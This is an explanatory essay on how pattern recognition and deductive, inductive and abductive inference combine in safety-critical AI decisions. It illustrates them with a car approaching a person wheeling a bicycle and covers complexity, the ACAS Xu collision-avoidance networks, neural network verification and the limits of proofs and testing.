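# Pattern recognition and symbolic inference in safety-critical AI decisions

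## Recognition, deduction, induction and abduction in one decision

An AI system's decision is safety-critical if a wrong or late answer could injure or kill someone, as when it brakes a car, suggests a diagnosis or classifies a radar track. Broadly, engineers can either train the system on examples, so that it matches new inputs to patterns in the old ones, or write down facts and rules and have it infer what follows. Early AI mostly used rules. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of work that joins the two, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano give the example of MYCIN, an early medical program that could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Such programs were transparent but worked poorly in complex, noisy settings. Neural networks, which learn from raw data, do far better at vision and language, but it is hard to tell why they gave a particular answer. Much current research is on how to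 combine the two approaches.

A car is approaching a person wheeling a bicycle across a road at night. Within a second or two, its software has to identify what is ahead, predict where it will be when the car arrives, and decide whether to brake. Recognition, deduction, induction and abduction can all contribute.

*Recognition*, short for associative pattern recognition, maps an input to an answer through correlations learned from data, without stated intermediate steps. For example, a neural network takes a camera image and returns a label with a score, such as "pedestrian, 0.81". The program contains no line such as "two legs, therefore a person". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with human abilities, lists perception and reasoning as separate faculties. Under this framework, automatic pattern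 matching would not normally count as reasoning.

*Deduction* is inference whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. From the rule "give way to anyone crossing" and the fact "this person is crossing", it follows that the car must give way. But the fact comes from the recogniser. If the recogniser misclassifies the person as a road sign, the rule never applies, and valid deduction does not help. *Grounding* is the link between a symbol in a rule, such as "person", and what the sensors register. Later logical steps do not correct an error in grounding.

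*Induction* is inference from observed cases to a general rule, which further cases may overturn. Suppose the car's makers have logged thousands of people pushing bicycles, nearly all moving at about 1.4 metres per second. They infer that people pushing bicycles move at walking pace. At that speed a person takes 2.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, while a car doing 50 km/h covers about 35 metres. Someone riding at 5 metres per second crosses the same lane in 0.7 seconds, while the car covers about 10 metres. Software that applies the rider's speed to the walker will predict that the lane will be clear 1.8 seconds too early.

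*Abduction* is inference from observations to the hypothesis that best explains them. The sensors detect two wheels in line and the swing of walking legs. "A cyclist" explains only the wheels and "a pedestrian" only the gait, but "a person wheeling a bicycle" explains both. Once the software adopts that hypothesis, it can apply the corresponding speed.

### Abduction step by step

Of the four, abduction is the least familiar and the hardest to pin down. Kakas, in *Abduction*, a reference article on its use in machine learning, gives the usual logical definition. There is a theory *T* (the rules the system already has), an observation *O*, and a hypothesis *H* that the system may add. *H* explains *O* if:

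1. *T* together with *H* entails *O*;
2. *T* together with *H* is consistent;
3. *T* together with *H* respects a set of integrity constraints, which are general truths that hold whatever else the system comes to assume.

As it stands, the definition would let an observation explain itself. For example, "there are wheels" would count as an explanation for "there are wheels". Kakas therefore restricts *H* to a list, fixed in advance, of "abducible" statements about things the system cannot observe directly.

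For the crossing, let *T* contain three rules: riding produces wheels, being on foot produces a gait, and wheeling a bicycle produces both. The observation is wheels and a gait. "Riding" fails the first condition because it does not entail the gait. "Riding and on foot" entails everything observed but violates an integrity constraint that nobody does both at once. "Wheeling a bicycle" passes, as does "a pedestrian passing in front of a parked bicycle" if *T* also covers parked bicycles.

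The logic yields candidate hypotheses but does not choose among them. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, splits the process into generating hypotheses and selecting one. The usual criteria for selection are simplicity, fit with background knowledge and the range of facts explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025), philosophers do not understand any of these well. A car can test the two hypotheses more directly by using another few frames of video, if there is time. These should distinguish the hypotheses, because the wheels of a parked bicycle will stay where they are as the walker moves on.

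Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", gave it a schema with two premises. If something surprising, *C*, has happened, and *C* is just what one would expect if *A* held, then *A* is worth suspecting. He also held that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that the schema cannot do this, because *A* already appears in the second premise and so something else must have suggested it. Salimi and colleagues allow that this may be no more than the retrieval of a familiar pattern. In a car, recognition would then supply the hypotheses for abduction.

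No selection rule can choose the right hypothesis if it is missing from the list. If the software's only options are "vehicle", "cyclist" and "pedestrian", it will choose one of those three, however poorly it fits. Bas van Fraassen called this believing "the best of a bad lot". Abduction is reliable only if the best explanation overall is usually among those considered, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little reason to assume that it is. Designers can reduce the problem by adding "none of these" to the list and having the system respond to that result with a cautious action such as slowing down.

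### What new facts can overturn

Two logical properties separate deduction from the other inferences. An inference is *ampliative* if its conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. It is *defeasible* if a new fact can overturn the conclusion while every premise stays true. Logicians call the formal counterpart of defeasibility non-monotonicity. In a monotonic logic, if *A* proves *B*, then *A* and *C* together still prove *B*, whatever *C* is.

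| Inference | Does the conclusion go beyond the premises? | Can new facts overturn it? | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No | No | Anyone crossing has priority; this person is crossing; so this person has priority |
| Induction | Yes | Yes | Logged walkers kept to walking pace; a few who ran would spoil the rule |
| Abduction | Yes | Yes | Wheels and gait suggest a wheeled bicycle; wheels that stay put suggest a parked one |

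Recognition has no row because these properties concern the relation between stated premises and a conclusion, and a recogniser states no premises.

The "no" for deduction applies to classical logic, but working rule systems often depart from it. Many use *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it. Sileno and Dessalles (2025), in *Exploring structures of inferential mechanisms through simplistic digital circuits*, describe this as deriving information out of ignorance. It is convenient for default rules but can be dangerous on a road. A program with the rule "proceed if nobody is crossing" will conclude that the way is clear whenever the recogniser does not report anyone. One more detection then reverses the conclusion, which strict deduction would never permit. A rule-based program is therefore not necessarily deductive, and its conclusions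 may be as open to revision as an inductive guess.

### Are induction and abduction distinct?

Induction and abduction have identical entries in the table, so the properties listed there don't distinguish them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both may rely on observed frequencies, but only abduction also relies on how well a hypothesis would explain them. On this account, even "all elephants are grey" can be an abductive conclusion, if someone accepts it because it would best explain why they have observed many grey elephants and no others.

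Gilbert Harman went further in 1965. As the book chapter *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* explains, he argued that warranted induction is always a special case of abduction. On his view, one may infer "all *A*s are *B*s" from "all observed *A*s are *B*s" when the general claim best explains the observations. Weintraub (2012), in *Induction and inference to the best explanation*, supports him with an argument about gaps in experience. People see many flames from too far away to feel any heat, yet they still believe that flames are hot, because distance explains the missing heat. But if someone eats cheese and feels no migraine, "cheese always gives me a migraine" is false, because a migraine cannot go unfelt. Engineers who clean driving logs have to make the same sort of judgment. They can discard a track that stops abruptly behind a parked van, because the van is probably hiding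 the walker, but a track of someone sprinting with a bicycle counts against the walking-pace rule.

In *Induction and Reasoning to the Best Explanation* (1980), Fumerton argued for the opposite reduction. Consider this argument: there are footprints on a beach; if a man had walked there, there would be footprints; so a man walked there. If a cow wearing shoes replaces the man, the premises are still true and the form is the same, but the argument is absurd. Fumerton argued that the original version relies on an unstated premise, that men made the vast majority of known footprints. Adding that premise makes the argument ordinary induction.

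If Fumerton is right, the inference from wheels and gait to someone wheeling a bicycle is only as reliable as the record of past cases behind it, so a car whose logs contain few such people would seem to have little evidence for it. But he also allows for a mixed form, in which induction establishes part of the conclusion and deduction completes it. Past cases may show that wheels like these belong to bicycles and that a gait like this belongs to someone on foot. If there is also good reason to think the two are moving together, the combination follows even when no log contains it. A recogniser trained on whole scenes has no such deductive step, so how well it handles a new combination has to be tested by experiment.

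Salimi and colleagues report that some scholars doubt that induction or abduction has a fixed essence. AI researchers mostly use a practical distinction that doesn't depend on how that philosophical dispute is resolved. For Kakas, abduction explains observations using a given theory, while induction adds new general rules and can start without a theory. *The cycle of abductive and inductive knowledge development* assigns abduction mainly to diagnosis and planning, and induction to machine learning. On that division, a self-driving car uses abduction while it drives, and its makers use induction when they learn from its logs afterwards.

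### Where neural networks and language models fit

Training a neural network is a form of induction, because it goes from cases to a general rule that further cases may overturn. Sileno and Dessalles place induction at the core of all machine learning, including deep learning and generative AI. Unlike "people wheeling bicycles move at walking pace", the rule that training produces is spread over millions of numerical weights, and nobody has stated it. Using the trained network is recognition, because the network assigns a label to an image without forming a new general rule. When a recogniser fails, the cause is often that the earlier induction produced the wrong rule from its cases.

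Running a network can be described as deduction, since every number in it follows with certainty from the weights and the pixels. But this deduction establishes only that the score for "pedestrian" equals 0.81, not that a pedestrian is there. Sileno and Dessalles make a related point about logic gates, which carry out inference even though their hardware contains only voltages and currents, not symbols. Whether a process counts as inference depends on the level at which one describes it.

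The word "symbolic" also causes confusion. It describes how a system represents things, not whether it reasons well. *Symbolic inference* means deriving an answer from explicit statements by explicit rules, so that a person can inspect each step. A language model's *written reasoning*, the intermediate text it produces before its answer, meets half of this definition. Its statements are explicit, but the model generates each word through learned correlations, without stated rules for getting from one sentence to the next. The text may still be a valid deduction, and a separate program may be able to confirm this. The text may also be a poor guide to how the model arrived at its answer, and experiments are needed to test whether it is.

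Researchers disagree about what a symbol is. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a Communications of the ACM news article about systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, Yann LeCun of Meta denies that people have discrete symbols and speaks instead of patterns of activity in neurons. Asim Munawar of IBM describes an architecture with no division between neural and symbolic parts. It is probably more useful for a safety engineer to ask which steps of a decision someone can check and what they can check them against.

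### Brittleness, efficiency and reliability

*Brittleness* is one of three measures for comparing recognition with symbolic inference. It means a large loss of performance after a small or irrelevant change in the input or the setting. A recogniser is brittle if it correctly labels a person with a bicycle but fails to recognise them when a shopping bag hangs from the handlebars. Rules can also be brittle. The rule "Anything with wheels belongs to the traffic stream" works well while the person is riding, but fails when they get off and walk with the bicycle.

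*Efficiency* covers the time, computation and expert labour needed to reach a decision. Time is the most pressing of these on the road. The driverless-taxi company Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that vision-language models, which interpret images using knowledge learned from text, are good at high-level reasoning about a scene but too slow for real-time control. Labour has been the biggest problem for hand-written rules. Munawar told Communications of the ACM that people had tried and failed to encode all human knowledge by hand.

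*Reliability* is the probability of acting correctly over a stated period and range of conditions. An example of a reliability claim is "Over a year of dry nights on city streets, the car gives way to 9,999 of every 10,000 people crossing." "The car is 99.99 per cent reliable" is incomplete because it leaves out the period and the conditions. Acting correctly includes acting in time. Burnell and colleagues use a self-driving car to illustrate that a system must identify hazards quickly as well as accurately. High reliability can hide severe brittleness. If one in every 10,000 people crossing were wheeling a bicycle, the car could fail to give way to every one of them and still give way to 9,999 of every 10,000 people overall.

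### Fast and slow thinking

Designers who combine recognition with inference often borrow their vocabulary from psychology. Dual-process theories hold that people think in two ways, one quick and automatic, the other slow and effortful. Daniel Kahneman popularized the labels System 1 and System 2 for these in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Communications of the ACM notes that people frequently liken neural networks to System 1 and symbolic methods to System 2, and Stan and colleagues cite the same pairing as a reason to build hybrids. In 2013, the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich proposed a stricter version that defines the second kind of thinking by its dependence on working memory and its capacity to handle hypothetical situations. They treat speed and accuracy as features that often accompany one kind or the other but do not define it.

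The theory is an analogy when applied to machines. Only tests of a particular hybrid system, not findings about people, can show whether it will brake sooner or make fewer mistakes. Symbolic inference is also not necessarily slower than pattern recognition in a machine. A processor can apply "give way to anyone crossing" to a single fact far faster than it can run a large vision network, although inference time can rise steeply as the number of facts and rules grows.

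The slow component need not be symbolic either. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the labels System 1 and System 2 for two parts of the company's model, both of them neural networks that Waymo trained on data. System 1, the fast part, combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data to identify objects and their properties. System 2, the slow part, is a vision-language model for rare and complicated scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, it can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

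## What theory says about the time each kind of inference takes

A trained neural network does nearly the same amount of work for every input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and passes on the results, so an image of an empty road takes as many multiplications as an image of a crowded one. Language models are a partial exception because they run the network again for every word or part of a word they produce, so written reasoning takes more time as the text gets longer. Symbolic inference usually involves a search, and the length of the search depends on the problem.

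A constant-time network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it cannot carry out a long search and can only approximate the answer to a problem that needs one.

A car keeps moving while its software computes a decision. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it travels 1.5 metres in 0.1 seconds and 30 metres in 2 seconds. If it then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 15 metres to stop. Suppose the person wheeling the bicycle is 40 metres ahead. If the decision takes 0.1 seconds, the car stops with 23.5 metres to spare, but if it takes 2 seconds, the car needs 45 metres to stop.

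### Results for the hardest cases

Complexity theory describes how running time grows with the size of a problem. By convention, a method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

*Propositional logic* joins yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not". The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for each statement makes a whole formula true. Thirty statements allow about a billion choices, and each further statement doubles the number. Checking a given choice is quick, which puts SAT in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that SAT is also *NP-complete*, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into it, so a fast method for SAT would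 give a fast method for all of them. Deduction, by contrast, requires a program to exclude every counterexample, because a conclusion follows from a set of rules only if no choice makes the rules true and the conclusion false.

Most researchers believe that no fast method for SAT exists. Maier (2026) explains in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that nobody has proved this since theorists posed the question, known as P versus NP, in 1971. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settled an algebraic counterpart of the question but left the status of SAT open. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had regarded the algebraic problem as a warm-up for the original since the late 1970s.

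*First-order logic* adds objects and the words "all" and "some", so one rule can cover every vehicle and every person. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its symbols. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide validity for all formulas. Validity is *semi-decidable*, meaning a program can eventually confirm every valid formula but will run forever on some invalid ones. While the program is running, a user cannot tell whether it will ever find a proof. A car's software can avoid this problem by assuming that the objects it has listed are the only ones in the scene. It can then replace "all vehicles" with the list and go back to propositional logic, although the formula may become much longer.

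In logic-based abduction, a program searches for a set of abducible statements that explains an observation, and testing each set by deduction requires another search. Twenty abducible statements give about a million combinations to test. In 1995 Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved that deciding whether any explanation exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems for which a computer could quickly check a proposed solution if it could get answers to SAT questions instantly. Abduction is therefore harder than deduction in the same language, unless classes that most theorists believe to be different turn out to be equal. In *Semantics and Complexity of Abduction from Default Theories* (1995), Eiter, Gottlob and Leone studied abduction from rules that allow exceptions. They found that the first-order version is decidable with a closed list of objects, but its complexity is exponentially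 higher than that of the propositional version.

This is not much of a problem if the car has only three or four hypotheses about one person, but it could be at a junction with dozens of half-hidden road users, because each road user multiplies the number of combinations of hypotheses.

Learning explicit rules, the symbolic form of induction, is a search through candidate rules. Suppose a log contains 20 yes-or-no features of each road user, such as "has wheels". A rule can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible combinations of conditions for a single rule, and far more possible sets of rules. Practical programs do not try them all. They often build a rule one condition at a time, keeping the addition that fits the data best, so they can miss a better rule that needs two additions at once. However, this search can take place before the car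 is on the road.

### Typical cases and deadlines

These results concern the hardest inputs of each size, and the formulas that engineers write may be much easier. When a modern SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a constraint that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Industrial formulas, such as descriptions of chip designs, have enough structure for this to let solvers skip most of the search, and solvers routinely settle some with millions of variables. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a theory-of-computing blog, argues more broadly that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that a fast method for all of NP would bring, while cryptographic codes remain unbreakable.

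The codes show that hard cases still exist, and some of them look easy. A formula which says that eleven pigeons fit into ten holes, one to a hole, is obviously false, but the time that standard solvers need for formulas of this type grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. An engineer who uses a solver to check a chip overnight can tolerate an occasional time-out, but a short average solving time is not enough for a braking system, which needs an answer before its deadline every time.

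One solution is to restrict the language. In a *Horn rule*, conditions joined by "and" lead to at most one conclusion, as in "if someone is crossing and the car is approaching, then brake". Deduction from propositional Horn rules takes time proportional to their total length. Abduction from them is still NP-complete when there are integrity constraints, although restricting the language further can help. *On the Complexity of Abduction* (Marek, Nerode and Remmel, 1996) shows that deciding whether explanations exist is very complex in general for the rule programs it studies, but much simpler for certain classes of them. The restriction also limits what the rules can express. A Horn rule cannot conclude "this is either a cyclist or a pedestrian", which the software might need to represent at the crossing.

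An *anytime algorithm* can meet a deadline because it produces a usable answer early, keeps improving it, and returns the best one so far whenever it is interrupted. At the crossing, its first answer might be "something is ahead, slow down". A few video frames later, it might reach "a person wheeling a bicycle, stop before the lane". This works only if the first answer is already safe. It also suits route planning, where an unfinished search can still yield a decent route, better than a search for a counterexample, which proves nothing until it finds one or finishes. Designers must also set rules for when a better answer is worth the extra time.

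### Doing the slow work in advance

Slow inference can also take place offline, before the system is in use. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is probably the best-documented example. Its output is either "clear of conflict" or an instruction to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the system's developers moved the calculation offline and then compressed the result.

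The first step is dynamic programming, which scores each manoeuvre by working back from its possible consequences. This is numerical optimisation rather than logical deduction, but like deduction it derives its answers from an explicit model. It is too slow to run in flight, so the developers ran it in advance for a grid of situations, defined by seven quantities such as the distance to the other aircraft, the two speeds and the previous advisory. The aircraft then only has to look up the nearest grid point and take the manoeuvre with the best score.

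The full table needed hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million grid points with five scores each, or just over 2 GB. Julian and colleagues put the practical limit for older certified avionics at about 120 MB, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It took four days to train and occupied 2.4 MB. Its best-scoring manoeuvre differed from the table's at about 2 per cent of the grid points, or about 2.4 million situations.

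The network was also 50 times slower than the table. A single pass took only 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but avionics hardware is slower, and an encounter with up to 30 other aircraft can require hundreds of passes in the one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Only one of them has to run for any given situation. After further changes to the training, they compared the small networks with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters:

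| | Lookup table | 45 small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Over 2 GB | Under 3 MB |
| Relative time per advisory | 1 | 0.97 |
| Near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| Probability of an alert | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Probability of reversing a turn advisory | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Probability of interrupting an alert too early | 9.7% | 8.0% |

The networks matched or slightly beat the table on every measure except reversals. Julian and colleagues attribute the gains to the networks' output changing smoothly between grid points, where the table's output jumps.

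Precomputation suits ACAS Xu because only seven numbers describe an encounter. Another quantity with ten possible values would make the table ten times larger. A car could store braking decisions for combinations of speed, distance and type of road user. But no table could list every possible camera image, so the car would still need a recogniser to identify the object as a person with a bicycle.

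### Verifying the network

Compressing the table into networks brings back some of the work that precomputation removed. An engineer can check a table one entry at a time, but a network also accepts every value between the grid points, so even millions of simulated encounters leave some inputs untested. Engineers can be sure that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is directly ahead only by proving it for the whole range of inputs.

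Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the network's units, called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But *n* units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network. A SAT formula can also be encoded as a network. Inputs between 0 and 1 stand for the formula's variables, one half of the network computes the formula, and the other half detects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that finds an acceptable input has then solved the formula.

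Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, splits on a unit's state only when it has to. They tested it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One property is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours total and timed out on the other four. It needed about 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum, so here too the typical case was far better than the worst one. Another check took 11 hours and found an input for which a network's advisory was inconsistent with the lookup table.

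The time also rose steeply with the range of inputs. For one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the inputs would alter the advisory, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1.

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. An annual competition compares them on common hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 queries from the ten original ACAS Xu properties within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three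 seconds for many of the queries. The best tools calculate upper and lower bounds on each unit's output over the whole input range. If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, the tool divides the problem and recalculates them for each part, with a graphics processor handling many parts at once.

Results for image networks varied. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which suggests that size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The test most like the crossing case checked whether at least one of an object detector's boxes would still identify the same object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but the detector was a much reduced version of a standard one and took images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The competition also included six image classifiers that their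 developers had trained to resist small changes. In 60,000 preliminary queries about these classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds in about 5 per cent of cases overall, and in 14 per cent for one of the networks.

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to supply proofs with their positive answers.

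Verification takes place before use, so it adds to development time, not braking distance. But developers have to repeat it after retraining a network, because the old proofs don't apply to the new weights. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain their network to remove the inconsistency they had found, which would have meant verifying it again. A runtime monitor avoids some of this work because it only has to check the current case.

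## What proofs and tests can guarantee

A proof about a neural network applies to a real car or aircraft only if its premises are true. The guarantees of induction, abduction and testing each depend on their own condition too, and checking these conditions is often harder than checking the reasoning.

### Sound rules and uncertain premises

A rule of inference is *sound* if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A proof that uses only sound rules is sound, however long it is. If a premise is false, the conclusion may be true or false, and the proof does not show which.

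Premises about the world are rarely certain, so even a valid argument can have a false conclusion. This can happen only if at least one premise is false, so the probability of a false conclusion is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Suppose the decision to brake follows from ten premises, such as "that is a person" and "the road is dry", and each has a 1 per cent chance of being false. The conclusion is then at least 90 per cent likely to be true. With a hundred such premises, the sum reaches 100 per cent, and the guaranteed minimum probability that the conclusion is true falls to zero.

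Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe two weaknesses of proofs about software. First, a proof may contain a mistake, whether a person or a program wrote it. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly, but it persists, as the wrong or unsupported answers in the 2026 verification competition show. The more fundamental weakness is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. A bridge designer can allow for errors in the description by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require. Software has no such margin because it fails on particular combinations of events, not when a measurable load grows too large. Testers have since found bugs in formally verified software, in places the proofs did not cover.

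Proofs about networks have the same limit. Katz and colleagues proved that a collision-avoidance network never gives a certain advisory, but their proof concerned the numbers entering the network, not whether the sensors had measured them correctly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a verified property of a model is useful in practice only if engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

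Those requirements are hard to state correctly because no list of exceptions to a practical rule is complete. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. One of his examples was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars must be present, unbroken and the right fit for the rowlocks, and one can always think of something else that could go wrong.

The rule "Give way to anyone crossing" also has exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car through or the person is crossing by a footbridge. These exceptions can have their own exceptions. If someone steps out from behind the officer, the car must give way after all.

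If a rule leaves out its exceptions, it is false, and sound inference from it will sometimes produce false conclusions. If it includes a phrase like "unless something abnormal is happening", it may be true, but the program can't apply it without establishing that nothing abnormal is happening. McCarthy's solution, *circumscription*, was to assume no more abnormalities than the known facts require. That makes the rule usable, but a new fact can now overturn the conclusion, so the guarantee of deduction no longer applies. Engineers can also shorten the list of exceptions by restricting where the system operates. A car that never drives in freezing weather doesn't need a rule about ice, although it needs a way to detect that the temperature is falling.

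### When the true explanation is missing

An incomplete list can do more damage in abduction, because more evidence may make the system more confident in a wrong answer. *Bayes' rule* is the standard way to update the probabilities of competing hypotheses. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observation if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

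Suppose the car's software considers only "cyclist" and "pedestrian", and starts by treating them as equally likely. In each video frame, the recogniser reports whether it detects wheels and whether it detects a walking gait. The person ahead is wheeling a bicycle, so it keeps reporting both. Assume it would report both in 2 per cent of frames for a rider, because pedalling sometimes looks like walking, and in 0.5 per cent for a pedestrian without a bicycle, because of wheels in the background. Each such frame then multiplies the odds in favour of "cyclist" by four. The last column of the table shows the result if the list also included "wheeling a bicycle", with a prior of only 1 in 1,000 and an 80 per cent chance of producing both detections in each frame.

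| Frames showing wheels and gait | Probability of "cyclist" with two hypotheses | Probability of "wheeling a bicycle" with three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 6% |
| 2 | 94% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With two hypotheses, the software becomes almost certain of the wrong one and predicts that the person will clear the lane at riding speed. A rider would produce five such frames in a row only about three times in a billion, but the rescaled probabilities don't show this, because they only compare "cyclist" with "pedestrian", which fits even worse. The calculation treats the frames as independent, but real frames taken a fraction of a second apart share many errors. A well-designed system would therefore become confident more slowly, but it would still favour the wrong hypothesis.

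Adding "none of these" to the list helps if the designers can decide how probable each observation would be under it. In this example, they might give it a prior of 1 in 1,000 and treat the four possible reports (wheels, gait, both or neither) as equally likely under it. The probability of "none of these" then reaches 79 per cent after three frames and 99.8 per cent after five. A full camera image has far too many possible observations for "equally likely" to be sensible, and the result depends heavily on what the designers choose instead.

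### Learning a rule from cases

Induction can't guarantee that a rule is true, but under certain conditions it can guarantee that a rule is probably close to right. Suppose a learning program chooses from a finite set *H* of candidate rules, and picks one that fits all *n* of its training cases. Let ε be the error rate that its designers will tolerate on new cases, and δ the risk they will accept that the chosen rule is worse than that. The guarantee holds if

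n ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of candidates. The proof takes three steps:

1. A rule with an error rate above ε gets any one random case right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits *n* independent cases with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the cases is at most |H|e^(−εn).
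3. Requiring this to be no more than δ, and solving for *n*, gives the bound.

For example, suppose the log records 20 yes-or-no features of each road user. If a rule can require or ignore each feature, there are 2²⁰ candidate rules, or about a million. For an error rate of 1 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, the bound is 100 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 1,690 cases. If a rule can also forbid features, the number of candidates is over 3,000 times larger, but the bound rises only to about 2,500 cases, because it depends on the logarithm of that number.

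The bound becomes useless if the set of candidates is too large. If *H* contains every way of sorting the feature combinations into two groups, the bound requires about 73 million cases, although there are only about a million combinations. For an image classifier with 138 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, it requires about 300 billion images. In practice, networks of this size often classify new images well after training on about a million. The simple bound doesn't explain why, so developers have to rely on tests.

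Even where the bound gives a useful number, it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. Suppose again that one person in 10,000 is wheeling a bicycle. A learned rule that gets only those people wrong has an error rate of 0.01 per cent, well within the designers' limit, and there is an 84 per cent chance that a sample of 1,690 cases contains nobody wheeling a bicycle. If the car then operates near a railway station where one person in 20 is wheeling a bicycle, the error rate rises to 5 per cent. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply near the station because the distribution has changed.

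One version of the guarantee still holds under distribution shift. The error rate in use is at most the error rate on the old distribution plus the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Here that distance is 4.99 percentage points, exactly the increase in the error rate. But nobody can calculate the distance before knowing what the new cases will be like. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as calling guarantees of adequate performance on "unseen operational data" the main challenge in approving learned systems.

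### How much failure-free testing can show

Testing a finished system on fresh cases avoids counting candidate rules. There is only one rule to test, so ln|H| is zero, and the bound for a 1 per cent error rate drops from 1,690 cases to 300. More generally, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so *n* independent trials without a failure give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run without failures would have had less than a 5 per cent chance.

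Systems that must almost never fail would need impractically long tests to show that they meet this standard. The most often quoted figure for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although Littlewood and Strigini note that it excludes software faults. Showing such a rate by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

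Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Observing a failure would take over a million years on average if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

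Fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so evidence gathered before the fix may not apply to the changed program.

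Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, they will fail together on one in 100 million. However, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates required. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. An input on which one version fails is probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Two recognisers that use different sensors could also fail together if a person with a bicycle is an unfamiliar shape to both.

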